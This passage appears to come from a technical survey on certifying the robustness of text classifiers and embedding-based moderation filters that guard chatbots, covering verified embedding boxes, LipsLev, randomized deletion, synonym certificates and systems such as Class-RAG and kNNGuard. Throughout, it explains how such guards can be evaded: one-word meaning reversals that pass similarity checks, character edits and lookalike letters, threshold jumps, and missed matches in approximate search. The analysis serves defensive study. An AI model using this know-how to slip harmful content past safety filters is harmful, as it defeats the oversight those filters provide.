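A version of Sentence-BERT with 22 million parameters embeds each sentence, and a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons labels it. The proofs cover only the classifier. Casadio and colleagues explain that the best verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while even the basic BERT encoder has about 110 million. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark that also limits verification to the classifier. Verifiers have 20 seconds for each of 1,080 regions in a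 30-dimensional embedding space.

The regions, which Casadio and colleagues call subspaces, are boxes with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 30 numbers in an embedding. The simplest box is a ball in the l-infinity norm, which extends a fixed distance ε from a sentence's embedding in every coordinate. At the other extreme, an algorithm starts with a single box around the whole positive class and shrinks it until it contains no negative training sentence.

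They also build boxes from rewordings. For example, six word-level edits of "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" give seven embeddings including the original, and the box spans the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate. Other boxes use typos or rephrasings by the language models Polyjuice and Vicuna. Rotating the axes towards the directions in which the embeddings vary most makes all these boxes tighter.

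Casadio and colleagues would prefer the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the points, but it takes too long to compute in 30 dimensions. The hull would also contain almost no new sentences, because seven points span at most six dimensions and so their hull has no volume in a 30-dimensional space. A box can cover new sentences only because it includes extra space around the hull.

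### Verified boxes and new sentences

*Verifiability* is the share of boxes in which a verifier proves that the classifier gives every point the intended label. *Generalisability* is the share of a test set of reworded sentences whose embeddings lie in at least one box. The table gives both for a classifier with ordinary training. The verifier, ERAN, overestimates the range of the network's outputs, as interval bound propagation does, so it can fail to prove true statements.

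| Region | Robot: boxes verified | Robot: new sentences inside | Medical: boxes verified | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box with ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Box with ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One shrunken box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

ERAN verified about 968 of the 989 smallest medical boxes, but all 989 together contained only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. Boxes ten times as wide, with 10³⁰ times the volume, contained 28.5% of the new sentences, but ERAN could verify only 5% of those boxes.

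Whether a region can be verified depends on its shape as well as its size. The medical boxes around Polyjuice rewordings had about 200 times the volume of the boxes with ε = 0.05, yet ERAN verified ten times as many of them. The Polyjuice boxes contained 3,222 new sentences, almost the same number as the 3,194 in the ε = 0.05 boxes.

The shares of new sentences that fall inside boxes also count sentences in boxes that failed verification, so the 47.7% for robot questions is not the share with a guarantee. Some test sentences also came from the same kinds of edit used to build the boxes, and some may be identical to the sentences the boxes were built from.

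A stronger verifier, Marabou, certified 11.7% of the robot boxes around rewordings and 61.6% of the medical ones. Casadio and colleagues then used adversarial training with attacks confined to the boxes, which raised the shares to 45.1% and 82.2% but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding Polyjuice rewordings to the training data instead lowered the medical share to 38.2%.

In a later experiment that mixed typos, word edits and Vicuna rephrasings, Marabou verified 73.5% of the medical boxes, and the verified boxes contained 70.6% of 15,530 rewordings. For robot questions, the figures were 21.9% and 21.7%. But the number of test sentences equals the number of rewordings generated to build the boxes. If they are the same sentences, nearly all lie in their own boxes by construction, and the percentage of rewordings in verified boxes must be close to the percentage of boxes verified.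 These results therefore provide little evidence about unseen sentences.

### Empty guarantees and wrong guarantees

Suppose a filter checks instructions to hospital staff and an invented encoder gives each instruction two numbers.

| Instruction | Embedding | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the drug if the patient has chest pain | (0.50, 0.50) | safe |
| Patients with chest pain must not get the drug | (0.74, 0.42) | safe |
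| Hold the drug back when a patient's chest hurts | (0.45, 0.62) | safe |
| Administer the drug if the patient has chest pain | (0.56, 0.58) | unsafe |

The classifier marks an instruction as safe whenever its two numbers add up to more than 0.7.

In a box that extends 0.05 in each direction from the first instruction, both numbers are at least 0.45. Their sum is therefore at least 0.90, so the classifier marks the whole box as safe. But the box contains neither paraphrase. If it contains no other sentence either, the guarantee covers only the original instruction, which the operator could have checked by running the classifier once.

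A box around all three safe instructions runs from 0.45 to 0.74 in the first number and from 0.42 to 0.62 in the second. The two numbers sum to at least 0.87 everywhere in the box, so it passes too. It also contains the instruction to administer the drug. The proof correctly shows that the classifier marks every point in the box as safe, but the operator wanted to know that every instruction in the box is actually safe, and the drug instruction is not. The verifier cannot detect this error because it receives only the box, the label and the classifier.

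A classifier that recognised the dangerous instruction would fail verification on this box, so higher verifiability can mean a worse filter. Training on the box would teach the classifier to mark the dangerous instruction as safe.

Because the box here is labelled safe, the filter provably accepts any dangerous sentence that falls inside it. If the box were labelled forbidden, the filter would block any harmless sentences inside it.

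### How close reversals lie

Real encoders often place sentences with opposite meanings close together. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a production guard that compares the embeddings of an instruction and its rewritten version, and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The guard missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.9608.

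Reversing an instruction may take only one new word, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word. Frias measured overlap as the number of words in both sentences divided by the number in either, and found about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

Other encoders show similar behaviour. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields (2026)* compares two long sentences that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings (2025)* tests a headline about polar bears, and most encoders did not place a paraphrase clearly closer to the headline than a negation.

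Frias's collections were small, and the encoders varied. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the best encoder ranked the paraphrase closer in 90% of comparisons on one task. A better encoder may therefore lead to fewer wrong guarantees, but each region still needs checking.

### Sampled rewordings and all rewordings

Casadio and colleagues propose several remedies besides building boxes from rewordings and training on them, including discarding rewordings whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.6 or less. The guard that Frias audited uses the same cut-off, and there this rule would have kept all 56 harmful edits, although Casadio and colleagues use different encoders.

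Two people also judged samples of the rewordings. One annotator said that 20% of 50 Vicuna rephrasings from the robot set no longer had the right label, and the other said 24%. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. The annotators often disagreed about which rewordings had changed class, so these rates are rough.

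Even a low error rate matters, because a single wrong rephrasing can widen a box in all 30 coordinates. If one in five rephrasings is wrong and the errors are independent, 59% of boxes built from four rephrasings include at least one wrong one. Errors probably cluster around ambiguous questions, which would lower this figure, and the similarity filter may remove some of the wrong rephrasings.

Casadio and colleagues define *embedding error* as the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. The highest value was 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 robot boxes. Those three boxes contained 101 rewordings of negative sentences, including "You a liar". About 744 of the 3,400 boxes had passed verification, so the rate among verified boxes was closer to 0.4%. Without the similarity filter, only one verified box contained a sentence of the wrong class. The medical boxes had no errors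 among 12,709 test sentences.

This test detects only rewordings of negative sentences. If Vicuna turns a positive sentence into a negative one, the result still counts as positive, so the test misses exactly the errors that the annotators found.

None of these remedies gives a guarantee for every version of a sentence within a stated amount of change. A sentence of 40 letters has 1,000 versions with one letter replaced, but the boxes in the later experiment use about one such version per sentence. The embeddings of the other 999 may fall outside the box. An operator could embed all 1,000 and check that they fall inside a verified box, but running the classifier on each would give the answer without a box. Certificates over character edits are meant to cover all such versions without listing them.

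A verified box guarantees that any sentence whose embedding lies inside it will receive the intended label. Casadio and colleagues suggest placing the classifier and its verified boxes in front of a chatbot as a filter. Checking whether a new sentence's embedding is in a box is easy, but the classifier already flags every sentence whose embedding is in a verified box, so checking the boxes as well doesn't catch any additional sentences.

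### Boxes under a nearest-neighbour rule

A lookup can replace the classifier, and no neural network verifier is then needed. As with raw inputs, midway planes bound the region where each stored item wins. A point z is closer to a stored item a than to a rival b exactly when

(b − a) · z < ½(‖b‖² − ‖a‖²).

Over a box with centre c and half-widths h₁, h₂ and so on, the left-hand side is largest at a corner, where it equals

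(b − a) · c + Σ |bⱼ − aⱼ| hⱼ.

If this value is below the right-hand side for every rival b, the whole box receives the label of a. The test is exact for a single a. If different items with the same label are nearest in different parts of the box, the test may fail even though the label never changes. Splitting the box can help in that case.

In the hospital example, suppose the lookup stores the first instruction as safe and an unsafe instruction at (0.20, 0.10). For the box around the three safe instructions, the largest left-hand value is −0.303, which is below the right-hand side of −0.225. The box therefore passes, which proves that the lookup will return "safe" for the instruction to administer the drug again.

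Convex hulls are even easier to certify, because only the samples need checking. The region in which a is nearer than every rival is convex, so if it contains all the sampled rewordings, it also contains their hull. But almost no other sentences have embeddings inside the hull of a few samples, so the proof guarantees almost nothing beyond what those checks already show.

The half-margin lemma also defines a verified region, a ball of radius d/2 around an embedding with margin d. For embeddings of length 1, Frias's similarity of 0.9608 between the instructions to withhold and to administer the drug corresponds to a distance of 0.28. If the instruction to withhold it had a margin of 0.6, the lemma would certify the same label for every embedding within 0.30, including that of the instruction to administer it.

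Storing the reversal as unsafe corrects its label and prevents any box that contains it from passing as safe. In the hospital example, however, it also changes the labels of both paraphrases to unsafe, because each is closer to the reversal than to the original. The one at (0.74, 0.42) is 0.241 from the reversal and 0.253 from the original, and the one at (0.45, 0.62) is 0.117 from the reversal and 0.130 from the original. Storing both paraphrases as safe would correct their labels, but other paraphrases could still land on the wrong side of a plane.

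## Text certificates measured in character edits

A certificate can also apply to the text instead of its embedding, covering every version within a fixed number of edits. The usual measure is *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The words "weapon" and "wepons" differ in four of their six positions, but their distance is 2 because deleting the "a" and adding an "s" turns the first into the second. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "waepon", also takes two edits.

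### How LipsLev bounds the effect of an edit

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, which computes a Lipschitz constant per edit for a small convolutional text classifier. The classifier looks up a vector for each character and combines the vectors in windows of five or ten neighbouring characters. It then replaces negative values with zero, sums the results over all positions, and computes a score for each class from the total.

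Levenshtein distance applies to characters, but the inner layers produce sequences of vectors. LipsLev therefore uses a related measure, the ERP distance. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, replacing a vector costs the distance between the old and the new one, and the ERP distance is the cost of the cheapest set of changes. Each step of the network then has a factor that limits how much it can enlarge a change:

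- One edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character vector. It costs at most the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
- Each character vector appears at every position of the sliding window, and each position has its own weight matrix. The factor is the sum of these matrices' norms.
- Replacing negative values with zero and adding up the positions both have a factor of 1.
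- For the lead of one class over another, the last factor is the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

The product of these factors, G, limits how much the lead can change per edit. If the winning class leads a rival by g, the certified radius against that rival is

**⌊g/G⌋ edits,**

where the brackets mean rounding down. The smallest value over all rivals is the certified radius of the text. With factors of 1.5, 1.2 and 2, for example, G is 3.6, and a lead of 8 certifies two edits.

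Ordinary training makes G far too large. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, an ordinarily trained network had 87.2% validation accuracy and a G of about 129, and none of its predictions could be verified. Penalising G during training gave either similar results or a nearly constant classifier. LipsLev instead divides each layer's output by that layer's factor, which keeps G at or below 1, but validation accuracy fell to 66.6%.

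### Verified accuracy and speed

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also checked every one-edit variant of each text by brute force, which gives the exact accuracy under one edit. For two edits they could only attack the classifier, which gives an upper limit on the accuracy. For each dataset, the table uses the version of LipsLev with the highest verified accuracy at one edit.

| Dataset | No edits | One edit, exact | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, LipsLev |
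|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |

On Fake-News, LipsLev verifies nearly all the texts that are in fact robust, though that result comes from only 50 texts. In a larger test on 1,000 texts, it verified 88.93% at one character edit and 4.27% at ten. On the other datasets, it misses many robust texts. Longer texts were easier to verify, probably because one character matters less in them.

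LipsLev needs only one run of the network, which took 0.0097 seconds per text on AG-News, compared with 29 seconds for brute force. An earlier verifier based on interval bound propagation took 32 seconds. It was slower than brute force because it has to process every variant through the first layers, and unlike brute force, it is not exact. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe LipsLev as four to seven orders of magnitude faster, but by their reported times it is about 900 to 165,000 times faster.

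The larger cost is accuracy. RoBERTa, a standard transformer, classifies about 95% of AG-News correctly, 20 percentage points more than LipsLev's network.

### Edits and the margin of a lookup

The same reasoning applies to a lookup. Suppose one edit, made to any text, moves the embedding by at most K. A text k edits away can be reached through a chain of single edits, so its embedding is at most kK away. By the half-margin lemma, the label survives every whole number of edits k with

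**k < d/(2K).**

With a margin of 0.6 and K = 0.1, the limit is 3, so two edits cannot change the label. With K = 0.35, the limit is about 0.86, so the certificate covers no edits. For a threshold rule, the condition is k < slack/K.

The part of LipsLev's network before the class scores is an encoder with a proved K, since it outputs a vector, the sum over positions. After training, this encoder's K is at most 1, so a margin above 4 would certify two edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unclear how large the margins would be in a nearest-neighbour lookup.

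Like L, K has to be proved rather than measured, because the largest movement observed in tests can be far below the true maximum if the test edits are poorly chosen. *Small Data, Big Noise*, a 2026 paper on training language models against noise, found that changing a letter's case usually leaves the embedding close to the original, while deleting a letter can split a word into different tokens and move the embedding far away. Even measuring every one-edit variant of a text certifies only one edit, because a second edit starts from a different text, where the movement may be larger.

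### Transformer sentence encoders

For an encoder whose embeddings have length 1, K = 2 is always valid, because no two such vectors are more than 2 apart. The margin d can't exceed 2 either, so with K = 2, d/(2K) is at most 0.5, which is too small to certify a single edit. With a margin of 0.6, certifying even one edit requires a K below 0.3.

No one appears to have proved such a K for a transformer sentence encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name the tokenizer as one obstacle. A single character edit can replace one token with several and shift the position of every later token. Attention is another obstacle because it has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

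A text encoder's vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter it have limited norm. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses such a limit to argue that a transformer is Lipschitz. The Lipschitz constant of attention then grows with the square root of the text's length, and the layers' constants multiply. Each residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, contributes a factor of 1 plus the layer's constant. In a model with 24 such connections around layers of constant 1, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

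These bounds also apply only to pairs of inputs of equal length, so they don't cover insertions or deletions. Luo and colleagues describe a form of attention based on distances instead of dot products. Its bound doesn't depend on the size of the input vectors, but it still grows with the length of the text. They call constraining transformers an open research problem. Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2 and 60% accuracy, but it had only two million parameters.

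*Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, still described LipsLev as a first step into language. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains CLIP's text encoder to be more robust to single-character changes but does not prove a bound.

### Checking every neighbour

An operator can avoid the need for K by embedding every one-edit variant of a text and looking each one up. Take a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 96, such as the printable ASCII characters and a line break. The number of variants is at most:

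- 100 deletions;
- 100 × 95 = 9,500 replacements;
- 9,596 insertions, after removing duplicates (doubling a letter gives the same text whether the copy goes before or after it).

That makes 19,196. If every variant gets the same label as the original, no single edit within this alphabet can change the decision. If one doesn't, the operator has found a working attack. The result is exact and covers the deployed encoder, its tokenizer and any shortcuts in the search, provided the system always gives the same answer for the same text.

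At an assumed speed of 2,000 short texts per second, checking all 19,196 one-edit variants takes about ten seconds. Two edits give roughly 19,196²/2, or about 180 million variants, which would take about a day. Three edits give around a trillion, so exhaustive checking is practical only for one or two edits.

The check suits stored items better than incoming messages. An operator could test in advance whether every one-edit variant of each forbidden text still matches. For 10,000 texts of this length, checking all the one-edit variants would take just over a day. The operator can save the variants' embeddings, which take up about 29 megabytes per text for vectors of 384 numbers. If the stored examples later change but the encoder doesn't, only the distances need recomputing.

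The choice of alphabet matters because Unicode has more than 150,000 characters, including Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Allowing all of them would give about 30 million one-edit variants. The filter can avoid this by deleting every character outside the 96-character alphabet before embedding. Inserting a Cyrillic letter then has no effect, and replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one is the same as deleting the Latin letter, which the check already covers.

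*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a similar check for embedding similarity, over a finite list of variants that the operator declares. It measures the most that the embedding moves under edits that should preserve meaning, and the least that it moves under edits that should change meaning, such as a negation. The second measure detects an encoder that maps every text to the same vector. Under a 1-nearest-neighbour rule, all the listed meaning-preserving edits keep the label if each moves the embedding by less than d/2.

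### Randomized deletion

For larger numbers of edits, randomized smoothing can use random deletions in place of Gaussian noise. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) develops this method for detecting malicious programs. The method deletes each element of the input independently with probability δ, classifies what remains, and takes a vote over many such copies.

Deletions alone are enough to certify insertions and replacements as well. If an attacker replaces one word, the random process deletes that position with probability δ, and what remains then has the same distribution as it would for the original text. An inserted word disappears with the same probability. After r edits, all the affected words disappear with probability at least δʳ, so no class's share of the votes can change by more than 1 − δʳ. In the worst case the winner loses that much and the runner-up gains it. If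 their shares are p and q, the certified radius is therefore

**⌊log(1 − (p − q)/2) / log δ⌋.**

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, this gives five edits. Even a unanimous vote certifies only six edits at this deletion rate.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to text, measuring edits in whole words instead of characters. RoBERTa was trained on texts with some words deleted, and each radius was estimated from 4,000 such copies of a text, at 95% confidence. SpamAssassin is a set of emails, and LUN and SatNews contain reliable and unreliable news.

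| Dataset | RoBERTa alone | With deletion | Deletion rate | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 94.84% | 93.33% | 80% | 2 words | 3 |
| IMDB | 93.47% | 88.26% | 90% | 2 words | 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02% | 97.81% | 90% | 6 words | 6 |
| LUN | 99.16% | 98.28% | 90% | 6 words | 6 |
| SatNews | 94.22% | 92.07% | 95% | 8 words | 13 |

For SpamAssassin and LUN, the median is the largest radius the formula allows, so the true robustness may be greater. Accuracy fell most on IMDB, perhaps because deleting a single "not" can reverse a review's meaning.

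A character edit changes at most two words, for example when an inserted space splits one word into two. A radius of two words therefore covers any single character edit, and at least half of the AG-News texts have this guarantee. LipsLev verified 38.80% of AG-News texts with a much less accurate classifier, but its guarantee is certain, while the two-word guarantee holds at 95% confidence for each text.

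Abad Rocamora and colleagues report the opposite result on AG-News. When they deleted 90% of the characters, randomized deletion verified at most 4.60% of texts at one edit. But they applied it to the networks they had trained for LipsLev, whereas RS-Del trains its classifier on texts with deletions.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and remain recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the deletion rate depend on length. On SpamAssassin, its best version raised the mean radius from 5.03 to 12.35 words, while accuracy fell from 97.81% to 96.93%. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, the mean radius never exceeded one word at the standard settings. Certification with this version took about two seconds per text.

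A lookup can use the same method by embedding each thinned-out copy and taking a vote over the resulting labels. As with images, the certificate covers the outcome of the vote, not the individual lookups. An encoder that wasn't trained on texts with most of their words missing will probably need further training first. RS-Del also allows a separate voting threshold for each class, so a filter could require less agreement to block a text than to allow it.

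RS-Del can certify far more edits than exhaustive checking can. On malicious programs, it reached 91% certified accuracy at 128 byte edits, using about a thousand classifier runs per program. Checking every variant would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

### Certificates for synonym substitution

Some certificates cover changes in wording instead of spelling. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies a classifier against replacing words with synonyms from a fixed table. It uses randomized smoothing with random synonym substitutions as the noise, and it works with large models such as BERT.

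The set of covered texts can be very large, since a sentence with 20 replaceable words and five options for each has about 10¹⁴ versions. But the set includes only substitutions listed in the table, so a text with a misspelt word or an unlisted synonym is not covered.

*Text-CRS* (2023) refines the method by choosing closer synonyms more often, since "excellent" and "admirable" are not equally similar to "good". It also has certificates for reordering, inserting and deleting words. When *CERT-ED* converted these certificates into edit distance, the radius was zero for any text longer than two words. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to large language models by masking some words and replacing them with similar ones.

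RanMASK, which masks random words, needs no synonym table, and its guarantee covers replacement by any word. In the CERT-ED experiments, its median radius was two replaced words on AG-News, at 93.91% accuracy, and six on SpamAssassin, at 97.65%. The guarantee doesn't cover insertions, even of a single word.

### Why none of these certificates covers paraphrase

"Withhold the drug if the patient has chest pain" and its paraphrase "Patients with chest pain must not get the drug" are each nine words long. It takes nine word edits to turn the first into the second, but only one to reverse the instruction.

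A larger edit radius can't solve this. Every text of up to nine words is within nine word edits of any nine-word sentence, so a certificate of that radius for the sentence would require the filter to give all those texts the same label. AdaptDel acknowledges that edit distance is only a syntactic substitute for similarity of meaning.

Synonym certificates allow many words to change, but each replacement must take the position of the original word, so they don't cover a sentence with a different structure. A bound on how far the embedding may move doesn't define the set of paraphrases either, because of the embedding gap. An operator can add paraphrases to a declared list and check each one, but the guarantee then covers only those on the list, and an attacker can write one that isn't on it.

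## Nearest-neighbour moderation filters in use

Retraining a classifier to recognise a new kind of harmful content takes days or weeks, while adding examples to a lookup can take seconds or minutes. Several moderation teams have built filters around stored examples for this reason. In some of these filters the lookup makes the decision, and in others it only supplies information to another model, so what a certificate would have to prove depends on the filter.

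### Filters in which the lookup decides

*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok catches new trends in harmful videos. A vision transformer turns a video's frames into an embedding, and a second version of the encoder also takes in the video's text. Training on 430 million videos moved the embeddings of videos with the same type of risk closer together, even if the videos look different.

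When a trend appears, TikTok stores the embeddings of some typical videos, called seeds. Moderators pick some seeds, and a clustering algorithm picks others from dense groups of similar videos. A new video's score is its highest cosine similarity to any seed. The system may flag the video for review, restrict it or escalate the case, depending on which threshold the score passes. The system also monitors its precision and adjusts the seeds and thresholds.

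Liang and colleagues tested the system on 25 trends, using 5% of each trend's videos as seeds. The lookup's ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a harmful video above a harmless one, was 0.996, against 0.853 for a classifier. On three live trends, the lookup found at least 95.8% of the videos, while the classifier found at most 2.1%. The lookup had examples of each trend and the classifier had none, but the system was built for that situation. Liang and colleagues report no test on deliberately altered videos.

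Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, use an existing language model as the encoder, with no further training. Their embeddings are the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer while reading a prompt. The filter stores a bank of 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the decision rule:

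- The filter takes the hidden states of the prompt's last token at nine layers. It standardises each coordinate with the bank's mean and standard deviation, then scales each vector to length 1.
- At each layer, the 13 nearest examples vote, with weights inversely proportional to their cosine distance. The layer's score is the rejected examples' share of the total weight.
- The filter averages the nine scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the two classes better.
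- An ordinary sentence encoder produces a second score in the same way, with a single vector.
- If one score is further from 0.5 than the other by more than 0.1, the filter uses that score alone. Otherwise it blends the two, weighting each by its distance from 0.5.

Mindgard, which helped develop the filter, reports the filter's results in *kNNGuard* (2026). Across six kinds of prompt, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87.4%, and the false positive and false negative rates totalled 26.3%. The filter took about 47 milliseconds per prompt, and building the bank took 7.95 seconds.

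Ronchetti's audit tested the filter on ordinary variation in prompt length, not on attacks. With two language models and a bank of short examples, the average ROC-AUC of the hidden-state score for harmful content fell from 0.742 on short prompts to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, where 0.5 is chance. The combined score's ROC-AUC fell less, from 0.778 to 0.721. Hidden states shift as a prompt gets longer, so long prompts land far from a bank of short ones. Giving long prompts their own bank raised the combined score's ROC-AUC to 0.886.

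### Filters in which another model decides

Meta's *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) stores 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe prompts, each with a short explanation of its label. A RoBERTa-based encoder called DRAGON embeds each new prompt, and a search finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. An eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 then reads the prompt and the four examples and outputs a probability that the prompt is unsafe.

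A vote among the four examples Class-RAG retrieves would always be a 2–2 tie, so retrieval alone can't decide whether a prompt is safe. Chen and colleagues tested how closely the language model follows the examples by reversing every label in the library and removing the explanations. The distances, and therefore the retrieved examples, stayed the same. A nearest-neighbour rule, such as copying the closest label, would have reversed every decision. Class-RAG's decisions changed on 99.49% of safe prompts but only 12.29% of unsafe prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's own safety training.

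Class-RAG scored 1.000 on unaltered test prompts, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.938 across these prompts and eight automatic alterations, such as typos, split words and lookalike characters, while the same language model without retrieval averaged 0.908. On a different dataset it scored 0.229, but adding 1,691 examples to its retrieval library, many from a separate part of that dataset, raised this to 0.791 without retraining.

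Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, embed prompts with BGE-small, a sentence encoder with 33 million parameters, and compare seven classifiers trained on 26,000 prompts. One classifies each prompt by a vote of its five nearest training prompts. It had the highest precision (96.3%) but the lowest recall (86.0%). They chose gradient boosting, which sums the outputs of many decision trees and reached 95.2% precision and 95.9% recall, so the selected filter doesn't look up stored examples. The paper's headline figure of 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds combines this model's recall with the speed of a different model.

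In the robustness test, the filter caught every prompt from two families of disguised harmful requests. It caught none of the 60 prompts from a third family until Ahmed and colleagues lowered the blocking threshold from 0.25 to 0.03. They report no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts at 0.03. That is hard to reconcile with a precision of 95.2% at 0.25, because lowering the threshold can only add false alarms. They did not test the filter against attackers who know the encoder or the classifier.

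### Requirements for a certificate

The TikTok, Class-RAG and Reflex-Guard papers state no robustness certificate, and neither Mindgard's account of kNNGuard nor Ronchetti's audit mentions one. A certificate would need either a proven bound on how far a permitted change to the input can move the embedding, or a check of every permitted change. The search would have to find the true nearest neighbours, and the database would have to stay fixed or change only in ways that can't weaken the guarantee. The proof would also have to cover any step after the lookup that affects the decision.

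| System | Proven encoder bound | Search | Stored examples | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | none | method not stated | seeds and thresholds adjust automatically | similarity threshold |
| Class-RAG | none | Faiss library, exact or approximate not stated | updates take minutes to hours | language model |
| kNNGuard | none | exact, over 100 examples | a new bank takes seconds | combined weighted votes |
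| Reflex-Guard | none | not used | fixed until retraining | decision trees |

All four systems use transformers, for which no one appears to have proved a useful bound. For short texts, an operator can instead run every one-edit variant through the complete filter. kNNGuard would need about 15 minutes to check the 19,196 variants of a 100-character prompt, at 47 milliseconds each. Videos have far too many possible pixel changes for such a check. Randomized smoothing would not need a bound, but it takes thousands of encoder runs per item.

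Ordinary changes in wording can move embeddings enough to worsen search results. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, measured this effect by altering queries and comparing nDCG@10, a score for the quality of the top ten results. On MS MARCO, a set of short web queries, misspelling one keyword lowered the score by about 42% for Contriever, an older BERT-style encoder, but by 6–12% for general-purpose encoders built on large language models. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered it by 22–27%, and paraphrasing the query by 13–20%, with little difference between old and new encoders. On HotpotQA, whose queries are about three times as long, paraphrasing lowered the score by about 3%.

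These figures come from document search, so they don't give error rates for moderation. They are also averages over random changes, whereas an attacker would look for the worst one. But they show that newer encoders are more stable against typos than older ones, though not much more stable against synonyms.

Certifying Class-RAG's robustness would require a proof that covers its language model as well as its encoder. Even if no single edit could change the four retrieved examples, the language model would still receive the edited prompt and might give a different answer.

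kNNGuard's combined score has sudden jumps. Suppose the hidden-state score is 0.70 and the sentence-encoder score is 0.40. Their distances from 0.5 are 0.20 and 0.10, so the filter blends them and gets 0.60. If the first score rises to 0.701, the gap exceeds 0.1 and the filter uses 0.701 alone. With a blocking threshold of 0.65, this tiny change reverses the decision. A proof can avoid the problem, because the combined score always lies between the two separate scores. If both provably stay above the threshold, the prompt stays blocked.

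The version of Reflex-Guard that votes among five neighbours has a simpler rule. If the votes count equally, its threshold of 0.25 means that it blocks a prompt when at least two of the five are harmful. This happens exactly when the second-nearest harmful example is closer than the fourth-nearest harmless one. As with a majority vote, the prompt stays blocked if its embedding moves by less than half the difference between those two distances. Extending this guarantee to the input requires only a bound on how far the encoder can move the embedding when the prompt changes.

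### Approximate search

Comparing an embedding with every stored item is slow when there are many millions of them. Li and colleagues note that large systems often use approximate search, which examines only the most promising part of the collection. For example, an index might sort the stored embeddings into clusters and search only the few nearest to the query. This can miss the true nearest neighbour if it is in another cluster.

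If the nearest blocked item is 0.4 away and the nearest allowed one is 1.0 away, the margin is 0.6. But if the index misses that blocked item and finds no other blocked item within 1.0, the filter allows the input. An index that finds the true neighbour for 99% of ordinary queries may still miss it for a particular altered copy, so its average accuracy can't support a certificate.

Under a threshold rule, an index that computes true distances for the items it examines may miss matches but can't report false ones. A certificate against collision therefore still holds, but a certificate against evasion does not, because the index may miss the match it depends on. If the index also compresses the stored vectors, its distances are slightly wrong, and the operator has to subtract a bound on that error from the threshold slack.

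Small collections don't need approximate search. Comparing a prompt with all 7,050 of Class-RAG's examples takes about 5.4 million multiplications for vectors of 768 numbers, far fewer than one run of its language model requires.

### Adding and removing examples

Operators choose these filters because they can update them, but an update can invalidate a certificate. The effect depends on the decision rule.

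If a filter blocks everything within 0.6 of a blocked example and an input lies 0.4 from the nearest one, the slack is 0.2. Adding a blocked example can only reduce the distance to the nearest one, so the slack can grow but not shrink, and a certified block stays certified. However, adding a blocked example can cancel a certificate for a harmless input. If the nearest blocked example is 0.9 away, a new one at 0.7 reduces the slack from 0.3 to 0.1, and one at 0.5 blocks the input.

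Removing a blocked example or tightening the threshold can invalidate a certified block. TikTok's feedback loop adjusts seeds and thresholds, so a certificate for its filter would be valid only for a specific set of seeds and threshold.

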